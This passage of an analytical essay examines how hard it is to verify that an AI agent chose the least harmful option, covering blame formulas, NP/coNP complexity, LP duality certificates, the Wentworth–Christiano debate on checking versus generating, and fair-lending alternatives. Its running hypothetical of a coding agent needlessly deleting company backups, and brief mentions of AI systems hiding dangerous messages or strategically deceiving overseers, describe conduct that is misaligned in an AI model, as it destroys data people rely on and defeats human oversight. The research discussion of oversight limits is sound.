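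Because *N* has to exceed the cost of every option, even an option that nobody thinks the agent should have taken can affect the result. Suppose the reviewer adds the option of buying a new server for $5,000 and raises *N* to 6,000. The agent's blame rises from 0.049 to about 0.050 if it could have compressed the logs, and from 0.035 to 0.0475 if it could not.

Taking the maximum assumes that the option set is complete. As long as *N* stays the same, adding an option can raise the agent's blame but never lower it, so a reviewer with an incomplete list can only calculate the minimum blame. If the agent could also have cleared a cache of downloaded packages without any loss, its blame was 0.05 whether or not the reviewer listed that option.

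The person who builds the model decides which options the agent has. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner represent the agent's choice as a variable and the available actions as its possible values, and they acknowledge that much depends on the modeller. Under their related definition of intention, for example, whether someone with a gun to their head acts intentionally depends on whether the model includes the option of refusing and dying. They also note that each action could be a whole sequence of actions, so the formula works with options described at any level of detail.

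The modeller also chooses whose probabilities to use. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings and the patient dies, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would use the probabilities the doctor should have had. Suppose the coding agent had ignored a notice about an audit, and so thought there was only a 0.1% chance that the company would need the backups. Its blame would be 0.00098 on its own estimate, but 0.049 on the estimate it should have made.

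To assess praiseworthiness, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner instead compare an action with a default, which is usually doing nothing. If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, a comparison with every alternative would give Bob full credit, because he could have shot Tom. The modeller has to choose the default, but no longer needs a complete list of alternatives to find out whether the agent improved on it.

*Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility* (Hammond and Belle, 2018) shows how a computer can learn the probabilities in the formula from data about past decisions, as well as how much the people who made those decisions valued different outcomes. But Hammond and Belle fix the variables and their possible values in advance. More data could improve the model's estimate of how well compression works but could not add compression to a model that left it out. The time needed to calculate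 blame also grows in proportion to the number of actions. At a thousandth of a second each, the 320 billion plans would take about ten years.

### When several agents could have acted together

The formula holds everyone else's behaviour fixed, which can make an agent's alternatives look useless. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, imagine 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish will die out if at least 10 of them overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, so each thinks his restraint would make almost no difference. They all overfish and the fish die out, but the formula gives each fisherman a degree of blame close to 0.

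Friedenberg and Halpern therefore calculate blame for the group by comparing what happened with what its members could have achieved through coordination. The cost of coordinating counts as part of the cost of each alternative. If no two fishermen speak the same language, that cost is high and the group's blame is low. But if they could have agreed on fines for overfishing at a modest cost, the group is quite blameworthy, even if its members would never have wanted to agree. An alternative counts if it was feasible, whether or not the group would have carried it through.

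They then divide the group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which averages how much each member adds to the blame of the possible smaller groups. Suppose two AI agents share the server, each keeps a 25 GB cache, and one of them deletes the backups. Neither could have freed 50 GB by clearing only its own cache, but together they could have, at a coordination cost of $200. If nothing else would have let the job run, and *N* is again 1,000, the group's blame is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04. Each agent's share is 0.02, even though only one of them deleted the backups.

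Friedenberg and Halpern give each agent only one action and leave longer plans to future work. Two agents on a server would probably need several steps, because one has to propose clearing the caches and the other has to reply before either knows the plan will free enough space.

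## Proving a breach and proving compliance

Even when everyone agrees which options an agent had and how harmful each one was, it can be much easier to prove that the agent breached a best-option norm than that it complied. Naming one better option proves a breach, so a breach has a short certificate. Compliance generally has none, because even a long list of worse options doesn't rule out a better one. This asymmetry is called one-sided verifiability.

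### Choosing which files to delete

In a simpler version of the disk case, the agent needs to free 50 GB and can do so only by deleting whole files. The server holds four files, and the expected cost to the company of deleting each is $9 for the 30 GB file, $5 for the 25 GB file, $6 for the 20 GB file and $10 for the 40 GB file.

If the agent deletes the 25 GB and 40 GB files, it frees 65 GB and loses $15. A critic can point out that deleting the 30 GB and 25 GB files would have freed 55 GB and lost only $14. The reviewer can confirm the breach with two sums.

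If the agent deletes the 30 GB and 25 GB files, comparing that choice with one other set of files cannot prove that it complied. The reviewer can instead list all 16 subsets of the four files, including the empty one. Six free less than 50 GB, and the other ten lose between $14 and $30. The agent's choice loses $14, so it was the best available. But the number of subsets doubles with each extra file. Thirty files have 1,073,741,824 subsets, which a computer could check in about a second at a billion per second. Sixty files would take the same computer more than 36 years, although a critic could still prove a breach with one list of files and two sums.

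In this example the reviewer can avoid checking every subset by keeping a table of the smallest loss that frees at least 1 GB, at least 2 GB and so on up to 50 GB, and updating it for one file at a time. Thirty files need only 1,500 updates. This shortcut works because the sizes are small whole numbers and the loss from deleting several files is the sum of their individual losses. If two of the files are copies of the same data, deleting either one may cost nothing while deleting both costs $500, and the table gives the wrong answer. When many files depend on each other like this, no known shortcut is fast in every case.

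A short certificate can also be hard to find. The critic may have to search as long as the agent did, or longer, to find a better set of files, but the reviewer doesn't have to repeat the search. Debate between AI systems, in which each system shows a human judge flaws in the other's answer, relies on the same division of labour.

### Why theorists expect no short proofs of compliance

If a computer can quickly work out how harmful an option is, the question "Is there a better option than this one?" is in NP, because a better option is a certificate for the answer "yes". The question "Is this the best option?" is the same question with the answers swapped, so it is in coNP, where "no" answers have short certificates.

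The hardest problems in this class are called coNP-complete, which means a computer can quickly translate any other problem in coNP into any of them. If the "yes" answers to one coNP-complete problem had short certificates, so would those to every problem in coNP, and NP and coNP would be the same class.

The standard coNP-complete problem is to decide whether a logical formula is a tautology, meaning that it is true whichever of its variables are true. One combination of truth values that makes the formula false is enough to show that it isn't a tautology. Checking every combination would show that it is one, but a formula with thirty variables has over a billion combinations. Logicians write proofs instead, which can be far shorter than the full list.

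In 1979 Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether any proof system gives every tautology a short proof, where "short" means no longer than some fixed power of the formula's length. Krajíček (2019) explains in *The Cook-Reckhow definition* that they counted any format for proofs as a proof system, as long as a computer can check a proof quickly, every tautology has a proof and nothing else does. This includes the systems in logic textbooks and calculations with polynomial equations or linear inequalities. Cook and Reckhow showed that a system with short proofs of every tautology exists exactly when NP = coNP. According to Krajíček, most researchers think such a system is unlikely to exist.

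Their example of a tautology that might be hard to prove states that *n* pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only *n* − 1 holes. Armin Haken later showed that its shortest proof in resolution, a simple proof system, grows exponentially with *n*. Samuel Buss then found short proofs in ordinary textbook systems by expressing counting in them. Someone who can count the pigeons and the holes doesn't need to consider every way of assigning pigeons to holes. A reviewer facing a billion alternatives may likewise find one argument that covers them all. But if NP ≠ coNP, no proof system offers a short argument in every case.

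Nobody has proved that NP ≠ coNP. It is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, so nobody should be more confident of it. If a computer could quickly solve every problem in NP, it could answer "no" as easily as "yes", and NP and coNP would be the same. William Gasarch polled 124 people, mostly computer scientists and mathematicians, for a survey published in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). Of those who answered, 88% thought P ≠ NP. Gasarch didn't ask directly about NP and coNP, but he did ask whether the polynomial hierarchy collapses. This hierarchy is a series of classes, starting with NP and coNP, whose problems combine "there is" and "for every" in longer and longer chains. If NP = coNP, the whole series shrinks to NP, so the answer of the 88 people out of 103 who said it doesn't collapse implies that NP ≠ coNP. Gasarch notes that the comments on that side all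 expressed a lack of confidence.

Even if NP ≠ coNP, many cases of a coNP-complete problem are easy. Programs called SAT solvers regularly prove that large formulas have no solution, and engineers rely on them. Paul Beame, one of Gasarch's respondents, described the leading type as "remarkably successful but also quite brittle" and added that it performs poorly even on some practical formulas that have short proofs. A reviewer could therefore prove compliance many times and still have no reliable method for the next case.

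### Grammars that choose the best candidate

In linguistics, there is a proof that checking for the best option is coNP-complete. In Optimality Theory, which linguists use mainly to explain pronunciation, a form is correct only if no competing form beats it. Each language has a ranked set of constraints, and one form beats another if it does better on the highest-ranked constraint on which they differ. For example, some English speakers pronounce "film" as "fillum". "Fillum" beats "film" if the constraint "don't end a word with two consonants" ranks above "don't add vowels", and loses if the ranking is reversed.

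In *Easy and Hard Constraint Ranking in Optimality Theory*, Eisner (2000) proved that deciding whether any candidate beats a given form under an Optimality Theory grammar is NP-complete. Deciding whether the form is optimal is coNP-complete.

His proof turns logical formulas into grammars. Each formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each candidate is one way of making the variables true or false. Each clause becomes a constraint, which a candidate violates if it makes that clause false. He then adds a special candidate that violates only the lowest-ranked constraint. A competitor can beat it only by violating no constraints, which means making every clause true. The special candidate is therefore optimal exactly when the formula can never be true. A short certificate that it is optimal would also be a short certificate that the formula can never be true, and theorists don't expect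 every such formula to have one.

The difficulty of the check depends on which competing forms it has to cover. Eisner gives a method for finding a ranking of constraints under which each correct form does at least as well as one named competitor. Its running time is proportional to the number of constraints. If each correct form has to do at least as well as all its competitors, even checking a supplied ranking is coNP-complete. Comparative norms for AI agents differ in the same way, since some require an improvement on one baseline and others require the best of all the options.

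Checking a pronunciation is also easy in an older kind of grammar, which applies a list of rules to a word in a fixed order. As long as each rule is quick to apply, the checker can run through the list and see whether the result matches the pronunciation. These grammars resemble threshold norms because the checker doesn't have to consider any other pronunciation.

The difficulty also depends on the number of constraints. Under some standard restrictions, once the ranked constraints are fixed, a computer can find the best forms in little more time than it takes to read the word. The hardness result applies when the constraints are part of the input, and in the worst case the work grows exponentially with their number. If this carries over to reviews of AI agents, a reviewer who always applies the same three criteria may have a much easier task than one whose list of criteria grows with every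 new policy.

Incomplete evidence makes checking harder still. A listener hears the sounds of a word but not its full structure, such as which syllable a consonant belongs to. The checker must then decide whether any structure that fits the sounds is optimal, and Eisner shows that this problem is among the hardest in a class that is probably harder than coNP. A reviewer working from an incomplete log of an agent's actions has a similar problem, because several actions may fit what the log records.

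Eisner also found a special case in which finding a suitable ranking is as hard as checking one. There is one correct form, and each constraint is either met or broken. Some ranking makes the form optimal unless a competitor meets every constraint that the form meets and at least one more. Nearly all the work is in ruling out such a competitor, because after that any ranking that puts the constraints the form meets at the top will do.

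### Checking only small changes

A reviewer might ask only whether some small change would have improved an action, rather than whether the action was the best of all the options. This is like asking whether a point is a local minimum of a function, meaning that no nearby point has a lower value. Checking nearby points can be just as hard as checking every point.

Suppose an agent can raise two settings on a server by amounts *x* and *y*, neither of which can be negative, and that doing so changes the expected harm by

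*x*² + *y*² − 3*xy*

Raising either setting alone adds harm. Raising both by 0.1 changes the harm by 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.01, so leaving both unchanged was not the best choice even among small changes. A reviewer can easily confirm this improvement once somebody suggests it, but to prove that no improvement exists, the reviewer would have to rule out every combination of settings. With thirty settings there are over a billion ways to choose which ones to raise, and the proportions matter as well. Looking only at tiny changes doesn't help, because halving both amounts divides the effect by four but still reduces harm.

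Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi used functions of this kind in 1987 to prove that testing for a local minimum is NP-hard, which means that a fast method would also solve every problem in NP quickly. *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions* (Ahmadi and Zhang, 2020) shows how the difficulty depends on degree for polynomials, which are sums of terms such as 3*xy* or *x*²*y*. A polynomial's degree is the highest total power in any term, so *x*²*y* has degree 3. A computer can quickly test whether a given point is a local minimum if the degree is at most 3. From degree 4 the problem is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays NP-hard even when all the numbers in the polynomial are small. A shortcut that depends on small numbers, like the table for the files, would therefore not work here unless P = NP.

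An agent might in principle avoid having to certify a difficult point by looking from the start for one that is easy to certify. But in a companion paper, *On the complexity of finding a local minimizer of a quadratic function* (2020), Ahmadi and Zhang proved that unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a local minimum of a degree-2 function over a region bounded by flat sides. The question had been open since 1992.

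These results don't make every limited check hard, because the reviewer can choose what counts as a small change. In the file example, the reviewer could ask only whether the agent could have kept any one of the files it deleted, which takes ten checks if it deleted ten files. But an agent that deleted the 25 GB and 40 GB files would pass, because it needed both to free 50 GB, even though deleting another pair would have lost a dollar less.

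### When compliance has a certificate

Sometimes a reviewer can prove that an action was the best, or nearly the best, without going through the alternatives. The usual method is to find a lower bound, a level of harm that no option could go below. If the harm from the agent's action is close to that level, no option could have been much better.

For the four files, the reviewer can get a lower bound by pricing disk space. At $0.25 per GB, the 50 GB the agent needs is worth $12.50. The table compares the loss from deleting each file with the value of the space it frees.

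| File | Value of the space at $0.25 per GB | Loss | Gain from deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GB | $7.50 | $9 | None |
| 25 GB | $6.25 | $5 | $1.25 |
| 20 GB | $5.00 | $6 | None |
| 40 GB | $10.00 | $10 | None |

At this price, the 25 GB file is the only one whose loss is less than the value of the space it frees, and the difference is $1.25. Any set of files that frees at least 50 GB frees space worth at least $12.50, so its loss must be at least 12.50 − 1.25 = $11.25. The agent chose the 30 GB and 25 GB files and lost $14, which is at most $2.75 more than the smallest possible loss.

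The price of $0.25 is the certificate. The reviewer does one multiplication and one comparison per file, so thirty files take thirty of each rather than a billion sums. The reviewer doesn't need to trust whoever suggested the price, because every price gives a valid lower bound. A price of $0.20 gives a bound of $10, and $0.30 gives $10.50. If an agent proposed a bad price, it would only make its own choice look further from the best than it was.

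This is an example of linear-programming duality. A linear program is the problem of finding the lowest total cost when costs and requirements are simple sums and quantities can be fractions. Its dual is the problem of finding the prices that give the highest lower bound on that cost. If the original problem has a best solution, the highest lower bound equals its cost, so the right prices prove that no solution costs less. If the agent could delete part of a file for a proportional loss, its best choice would be to delete the whole 25 GB file and 25 GB of the 40 GB file, for a loss of $5 + $6.25 = $11.25, which equals the bound.

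Because files can't be split, a gap remains between the best choice, which loses $14, and the highest bound any price gives, which is $11.25. All the losses are whole dollars, so the reviewer can raise the bound to $12. Considering two cases closes the rest of the gap. If a set includes the 40 GB file, it needs at least one more file, and the cheapest costs $5, so the total is at least $15. If it doesn't include the 40 GB file, it needs the 30 GB file and at least one other, because the 25 GB and 20 GB files together free only 45 GB. That costs at least $14. Programs that solve large problems of this kind combine bounds and cases similarly, but the number of cases can grow exponentially. If NP ≠ coNP, some collections of files, with sizes many digits long, have no short proof of any kind that a given choice is the best.

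The bound also depends on knowing all the options and the loss from each. If the server holds a fifth file of 10 GB that would cost $1 to delete, the agent could have deleted it with the 40 GB file and lost $11. The price certificate would still look correct to a reviewer who didn't know about the fifth file. An error in the losses has the same effect. If deleting the 40 GB file would really have cost $4 rather than $10, deleting it with the 25 GB file would have lost only $9.

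A few bounds hold even when nobody can list the options. If harm cannot be negative, an agent that did no harm has complied with "take the least harmful option". In the original disk case, compressing the logs had an expected harm of $20, so it was at most $20 worse than any other option, including the second disk, the package cache and anything nobody thought of. This bound depends on the $20 estimate being right, and it fails if the norm also counts benefits, since some option might have left the company better off. The bound is also not much use when the harm is large. For the deletion of the backups, it shows only that the agent could not have done more than $2,000 better.

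### What a failed search shows

When no useful bound is available, a reviewer can search for a better alternative and count a failed search as evidence of compliance. The strength of this evidence depends on how the search generates its alternatives.

Suppose a program generates 300 alternatives independently of each other, and none is better than the agent's action. If a fraction *p* of the program's output is better, the chance that none of the 300 is better is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is just under 5% when *p* is 1%. The reviewer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of what the program generates is better than the agent's action. If none of *n* alternatives is better, the limit is about 3/*n*, so generating 3,000 would reduce it to 0.1%.

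This doesn't mean there is a 99% or 95% probability that the agent complied. Thirty files have about a billion subsets, so 1% of them is more than ten million, and a single better one is enough for a breach. If exactly one subset were better, the program's 300 random draws would have only about one chance in 3.6 million of finding it.

A language model asked to suggest alternatives should do much better than random choice, since it is likely to suggest sensible options more often than silly ones. But the result still applies only to what that model suggests in answer to that prompt. If it suggests compressing the logs once in a thousand answers, 300 answers will leave out compression about 74% of the time. If it never suggests compression, more answers won't help. Using a different model or prompt may help more than drawing again from the same one. (Searches for fairer lending or hiring models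 face a similar limit, since finding one can be computationally hard even when it exists.)

The calculation assumes that the draws are independent. When a model lists 300 alternatives in a single answer, the later ones can depend on the earlier ones, so the 1% limit doesn't follow. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every better alternative. If the reviewer would miss half of them, the limit rises to about 2%.

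An agent can obtain the same assurance before it acts. If it draws 300 options independently from the program that generates them and takes the least harmful, it can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the program's output would be less harmful, provided it judged the harms correctly. A reviewer who samples from the same program afterwards does about as much work as the agent would have done. If the program never generates the best option, neither the agent nor the reviewer will find it.

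## The argument that checking loses its advantage

Checking whether an agent complied is no easier than generation when the reviewer has to repeat the agent's whole search. The argument below is that reviewers always have to do this when they apply best-option norms in open-ended settings.

1. An action complies with a best-option norm only if no available option is better.
2. A checker can know that no option is better only by ruling out the whole option set.
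3. Ruling out the whole set costs as much as finding the best option.
4. In an open-ended setting, nobody can list the option set.

Therefore, checking has no advantage over generation in open-ended settings.

Premise 1 is true by definition, but only for best-option norms. The argument doesn't apply to the employer who gives the cashier a stool, since any effective accommodation is enough. The other premises all need correcting, and the corrected argument supports a conclusion about only one kind of checking.

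### Ruling out options without examining them

Premise 2 is true if one general argument can rule out many options at once, and false if the checker has to examine each option. For example, the expression (*x* − 3)² is smallest when *x* is 3, because it is then 0 and a square can't be negative. This argument rules out infinitely many other values of *x* without listing them. A lower bound on harm, such as the one from pricing disk space, likewise rules out many of an agent's options at once.

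A reviewer can sometimes check the agent's method instead of its choice. Keeping a table of the smallest losses always gives the best set of files to delete, provided that the total loss is the sum of the losses from each file. If an engineer spends 40 hours confirming that a program applies this method correctly, and the program then makes 10,000 choices, the check works out to less than 15 seconds per choice. But most AI agents choose by running a language model, and nobody has proved that a language model finds the best option. A good record on past tasks is evidence about the next one, but it doesn't rule out that the model missed a better option.

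### What the search costs

Without a bound or a proven method, the reviewer has to search. Anyone who can find the best option can check another person's choice by comparing the two. For thirty files, the agent needs 1,500 table updates to choose, and the reviewer needs 1,500 updates and one comparison to check, so the reviewer does about as much work as the agent.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, makes a general version of this point in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post by fellow researcher John Wentworth. A checker who receives a problem with a proof of the answer, and who knows a method for finding proofs, can accept a blank page as the proof and run the method themselves. Checking is therefore never harder than generation, as long as the problem is fixed and the checker can choose the format of the proofs.

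Checking a choice might still be much easier than finding the best one, since the agent has already supplied a candidate. But in the file example, anyone with a fast way to check choices could also use it to find the best one. Suppose a program can determine, for any collection of files, whether a given choice loses the least. There are thirty files, and the smallest possible loss is a whole number of dollars no greater than $1,000,000. If we add an imaginary 50 GB file that would cost $500,000 to delete, we can use the program to check whether deleting only that file is the best choice. If it isn't, deleting some set of real files loses less than $500,000. Repeating the check with a new cost for the imaginary file halves the remaining range each time, so 20 checks are enough to find the smallest loss.

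We can find which files to delete with another 30 questions, one for each real file. We take the files out of the collection one at a time, each time using the imaginary file to ask whether the smallest loss has gone up. If it has, we put the file back; otherwise, we leave it out. The real files still in the collection at the end are the ones to delete.

Finding the best choice therefore takes about 50 checks, so checking can't be thousands of times faster than the best way of finding an answer. Premise 3 is roughly right for problems like this one, with two qualifications. A reviewer may get an easy collection of files, but the program has to work on every collection. The agent may also give the reviewer a certificate, such as a good price for disk space, while the program works without help.

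### Complying by habit or luck

Checking whether an agent chose the best option takes as much work as reliably finding that option, but an agent can comply without finding out which option is best. For example, a coding agent may compress the logs whenever a disk fills up because it saw this done many times in training. It decides in a second, without comparing options. If compression was the least harmful option, the agent complied, but a reviewer would have to do much more work than the agent did to confirm this. Likewise, an agent that picked one of the 16 subsets of the four files at random would have a one in 16 chance of picking the best, without adding up any losses.

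In these cases, checking is harder than generation. Wentworth gives an extreme example in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program will halt. Wentworth thinks people have drawn too much from the conjecture that P ≠ NP. The conjecture supports the view that checking is easier than generation, but only for problems whose solutions are already easy to check.

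Some commenters object that the example changes the task. A Sudoku solver has to solve the puzzle on the page, while Wentworth's programmer may write any program that halts. When the program is fixed, finding is again harder than checking. *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, compares finding true statements about what a program does with checking statements that someone has supplied. It proves a version of Rice's theorem, which limits what programs can decide about other programs, for both tasks. But it also formalizes the common belief that finding the statements is harder.

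Another commenter compares Wentworth's example to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do this by making a twelve-inch pile. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means, but the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can send back any program that doesn't obviously halt. On this view, some borderline cases are hard to check, but they matter little to people who delegate work, who can insist on work that is easy to check.

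Insisting on an easy case works for sand because there is plenty of room above six inches. A best-option norm leaves no such room, since nothing is better than the best option. If the reviewer sends back the best option because nobody can confirm that it is the best, any replacement will be worse, unless there was a tie. The reviewer can ask the agent for a better justification but not for a clearer case of compliance. (A norm that accepted anything close to the best would restore some of the room.)

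Whether the agent can justify its choice depends on how it made it. One commenter points out that multiplying two primes is easy, but telling whether a large number is the product of two primes is hard. However, a person who multiplies 1,009 by 1,013 to get 1,022,117 already has the two primes and can hand them over, so checking takes only one multiplication and two primality tests. An agent that compressed the logs out of habit has nothing similar to hand over, and if asked for a justification, it will have to do the search it skipped.

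### The agent faces the same unlisted options

Premise 4 is true, but it is a problem for the agent as well as the reviewer. An agent that compares deleting, waiting and compressing may never learn that the nightly job has a setting that lets it run with only 10 GB. If nobody can list the options, neither the agent nor the reviewer can be sure the agent has found the best one. Checking then has no advantage over reliable generation, but only because neither is possible without a bound. This differs from the more familiar worry that a capable agent will know which option is best while its reviewer can't tell.

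The agent and the reviewer may still have different information. While the agent was working, it could have listed the contents of the package cache in a second. A month later, the reviewer may have only the log, and the server may have changed. But the reviewer may have more time, and may know how ten other agents dealt with a full disk. If one of them changed the setting on the job, the reviewer learns of an option that this agent missed. That could prove a breach, but if none of the ten did better, a better option might still have existed.

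A participant in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, also by Wentworth, suggests that people who produce something can stay within the part of a subject they understand, while people who check it have to deal with whatever they are given. Writing code is therefore often easier than validating someone else's. Staying within what an agent understands helps when the norm is a threshold, such as "the program must not crash". It helps much less under a best-option norm, because the best option may lie outside what the agent understands.

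### Three tasks for a checker

People use "checking" for at least three tasks, which require different things of the checker.

| Task | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking two given actions | Was compressing the logs less harmful than deleting the backups? | An estimate of the harm from each |
| Catching a breach | Was anything less harmful than deleting the backups? | One better alternative |
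| Certifying compliance | Was compressing the logs the least harmful option? | A bound, a proven method or a search of the whole option set |

The four-premise argument applies only to certifying compliance. A checker who ranks two given actions doesn't need to know what else the agent could have done. Ranking can still be hard, because somebody has to estimate the chance that the company will need the backups, but a longer option set doesn't make it harder. Ranking is also enough to find the best action on a short list. If the rankings are consistent, 299 comparisons will find the best of 300 proposals.

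Catching a breach takes more work when better alternatives are rarer. If a program suggests alternatives independently and a tenth of them are better than the agent's action, the reviewer will need ten suggestions on average to find a better one. If only one in 10,000 is better, the reviewer will need 10,000 on average. Careless choices tend to be easy to catch because many alternatives are better, and a second AI system can do the searching. But a very harmful choice can be hard to catch if hardly anybody would think of the only better alternative.

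Certifying that software is secure can be much harder than catching a flaw in it. In the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the commenter who used the sand pile concedes that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security flaw. But once someone correctly points out a flaw, it is usually easy to confirm. The commenter looked at results from a competition to write C code with hidden malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them. If AI systems can point out flaws, people may need only to confirm them.

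Another participant doubts that this is enough. An AI system can point out a flaw, a programmer can fix it, and they can repeat this many times without having good reason to believe that no flaws remain. A third says that checking a plan for a hidden dangerous message is "more co-NPish than NP-ish", because even a harmless plan doesn't come with evidence that it contains no such message. Errors can also survive for years when nobody is trying to hide them. For eleven years, mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's flawed proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any flat map.

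The same piece of work can also raise both an easy question and a hard one. A programmer in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* can usually review a colleague's finished code much faster than they could have written it. But they often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, and they would rather run the project themselves to be confident about that. Whether the code works is close to a threshold question, while judging whether it was the right feature requires comparing it with what else the colleague could have built.

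### Wentworth and Christiano on delegation

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth explains why he and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, expect such different things from AI. He thinks Christiano believes that solutions are generally easy to check, and that people can therefore delegate most AI safety research to AI systems. Wentworth gives almost no probability to the view that checking is generally this easy. He expects that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would find faults that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. For instance, he has often had a sore neck from working at a badly positioned screen, and it took him some effort to work out the cause. Because buyers don't notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects research delegated to AI systems to have similar hidden faults.

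He complains that although his chair holds him up and his fridge keeps food cold, better ones were possible at a price worth paying. Several participants reply that buyers don't need the best. Buyers can tell that a chair is comfortable or that a bottle doesn't leak, even though they couldn't make either, and finding every possible improvement would take far more time than they have for the purchase. This is a good defence of delegation when good enough will do, but it doesn't show that anyone can certify the best option.

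Another reply is that Wentworth has attacked the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue is only that checking is easier than generation. Hidden faults in a fridge would count against that claim only if building a better fridge were easier than noticing the faults.

That reply is correct about fridges, but it relies on a meaning of "generation" that doesn't fit an agent under a comparative norm. Leike's *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* likewise compares choosing a smartphone with building one. Choosing is much easier than building, but under a comparative norm the agent is the one choosing. Suppose a shop stocks 40 phones and each takes ten minutes to assess. Choosing the best takes 400 minutes. Confirming that someone else chose the best takes just as long, unless the checker trusts some of the buyer's assessments.

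Wentworth's example of a problem outside NP is choosing the best fridge, which he can't write a test for. A participant answers that the difficulty has little to do with computing power. If Wentworth could write a quick rule for scoring fridges, he could score them all and pick the best. This seems right, and it means the fridge is a poor illustration of the four-premise argument. A shop has a short list of fridges, so clearer values would settle the choice, but they wouldn't reveal an unknown second disk on the company's server.

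In another of Wentworth's examples, checking is hard because information is missing. A hundred workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does, and the product fails. A worker who made one connector may never learn whether it was at fault. This is a threshold norm, because the question is whether the connector worked, not whether a better one was possible.

Several participants doubt that Wentworth describes Christiano's view correctly. One says Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy, and thinks it is hard to tell whether someone is good at their job. Another complains that Christiano never replied. Christiano had already stated his view in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says there that Yudkowsky seems to argue that people couldn't check an AI system's contributions to safety research.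 He calls this claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks checking is much easier than generation in practically every area of research and development.

The supporting examples in the discussion of that post include recognising a good computer science paper, confirming that general relativity explains the observations, and testing whether a new graphics chip works. In each case, the checker asks whether the work is good or achieves a definite goal, and doesn't have to confirm, for instance, that no better chip was possible. Christiano could therefore be right about most research while the argument about certifying compliance also holds. One participant objects that even judging whether work is good takes expertise, because much of an expert's skill is knowing what to ask. A customer can see that a program runs but may not think to ask how hard it will be to modify.

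How much checking delegation requires remains in dispute. The commenter with the sand pile example says it requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. A critic responds that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing an error carried the death penalty. The commenter answers that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either, which repeats the parity point.

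For the risks that worry Wentworth most, a meaningful chance of catching a breach isn't enough. He argues in the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that a single property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it and they can't check it. His possible examples include whether an AI system is strategically deceiving people and whether it is building another AI system. Suppose a reviewer has an independent 20% chance of catching each breach. If an agent needlessly deletes backups 20 times, the reviewer has almost a 99% chance of catching at least one case, and the company can then fix or replace the agent. But if one breach is enough to cause a catastrophe, the reviewer has an 80% chance of missing it.

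## Less discriminatory algorithms in lending and hiring

Some US discrimination cases depend on whether a company could have used a fairer method that worked just as well. Researchers have probably studied the search for alternatives more precisely for this comparative norm than for any other. Many of the disputed methods are now machine learning models, and a developer can produce and measure hundreds of alternatives to such a model.

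A policy has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but leaves a legally protected group with worse outcomes. For example, a lender's credit model may not use an applicant's sex and still approve 60% of men and 40% of women. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) sets out the three steps that courts generally follow in employment cases under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act.

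1. The plaintiff shows that the practice has a disparate impact, usually with statistics.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff shows that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same need, and that the employer could have found it without undue hardship.

A plaintiff who fails at the third step loses the case. That step is the EU's necessity test, except that it compares alternatives on accuracy and disparity instead of effectiveness and burden. The plaintiff has to show a breach, which should be easier than showing compliance.

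### Equally accurate models with different disparities

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. One model approves all 50 men who would repay and 10 who wouldn't, but only 40 of the 50 women who would repay and none who wouldn't. It therefore approves 60% of men and 40% of women. Another model wrongly rejects five people and wrongly approves five in each group, so it approves 50% of both. Each model makes 20 mistakes and is 90% accurate, but the second eliminates the first's 20-percentage-point disparity in approval rates.

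Two equally accurate models can disagree about particular applicants, which researchers call model multiplicity. It arises partly because training involves chance, such as which records the developer samples and the order in which the program processes them, so running the same training program twice can produce two such models. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) reports an argument by Emily Black and colleagues that a company can hardly call a disparity necessary when equally accurate models exist, and so should search those models itself before using one.

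Accuracy and equal approval rates conflict once a model is accurate enough. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, a model that was always right would have a disparity of 20 points. Removing the disparity with the fewest errors means rejecting 20 men who would repay or approving 20 women who wouldn't, which leaves the model 90% accurate. Any model that is at most 90% accurate on these applicants therefore has an alternative that is at least as accurate and has no disparity. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, prove a general version of this result and conclude that the conflict rarely excuses a company in practice, because few real models are accurate enough for it to arise. They add that an alternative may be hard to find even when it exists. In this example, a lender could build the 90% accurate alternative only by knowing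 in advance who would repay.

### Alternatives that only look better

A plaintiff can almost always produce a model that looks better than the company's on the available data. Suppose a lender developed its model on 10,000 past borrowers and has since used it on 2,000 new applicants. A court has to measure accuracy on the past borrowers, because new loans can take years to repay and nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The court can measure disparity on the new applicants, since it needs only each person's group and the model's decision.

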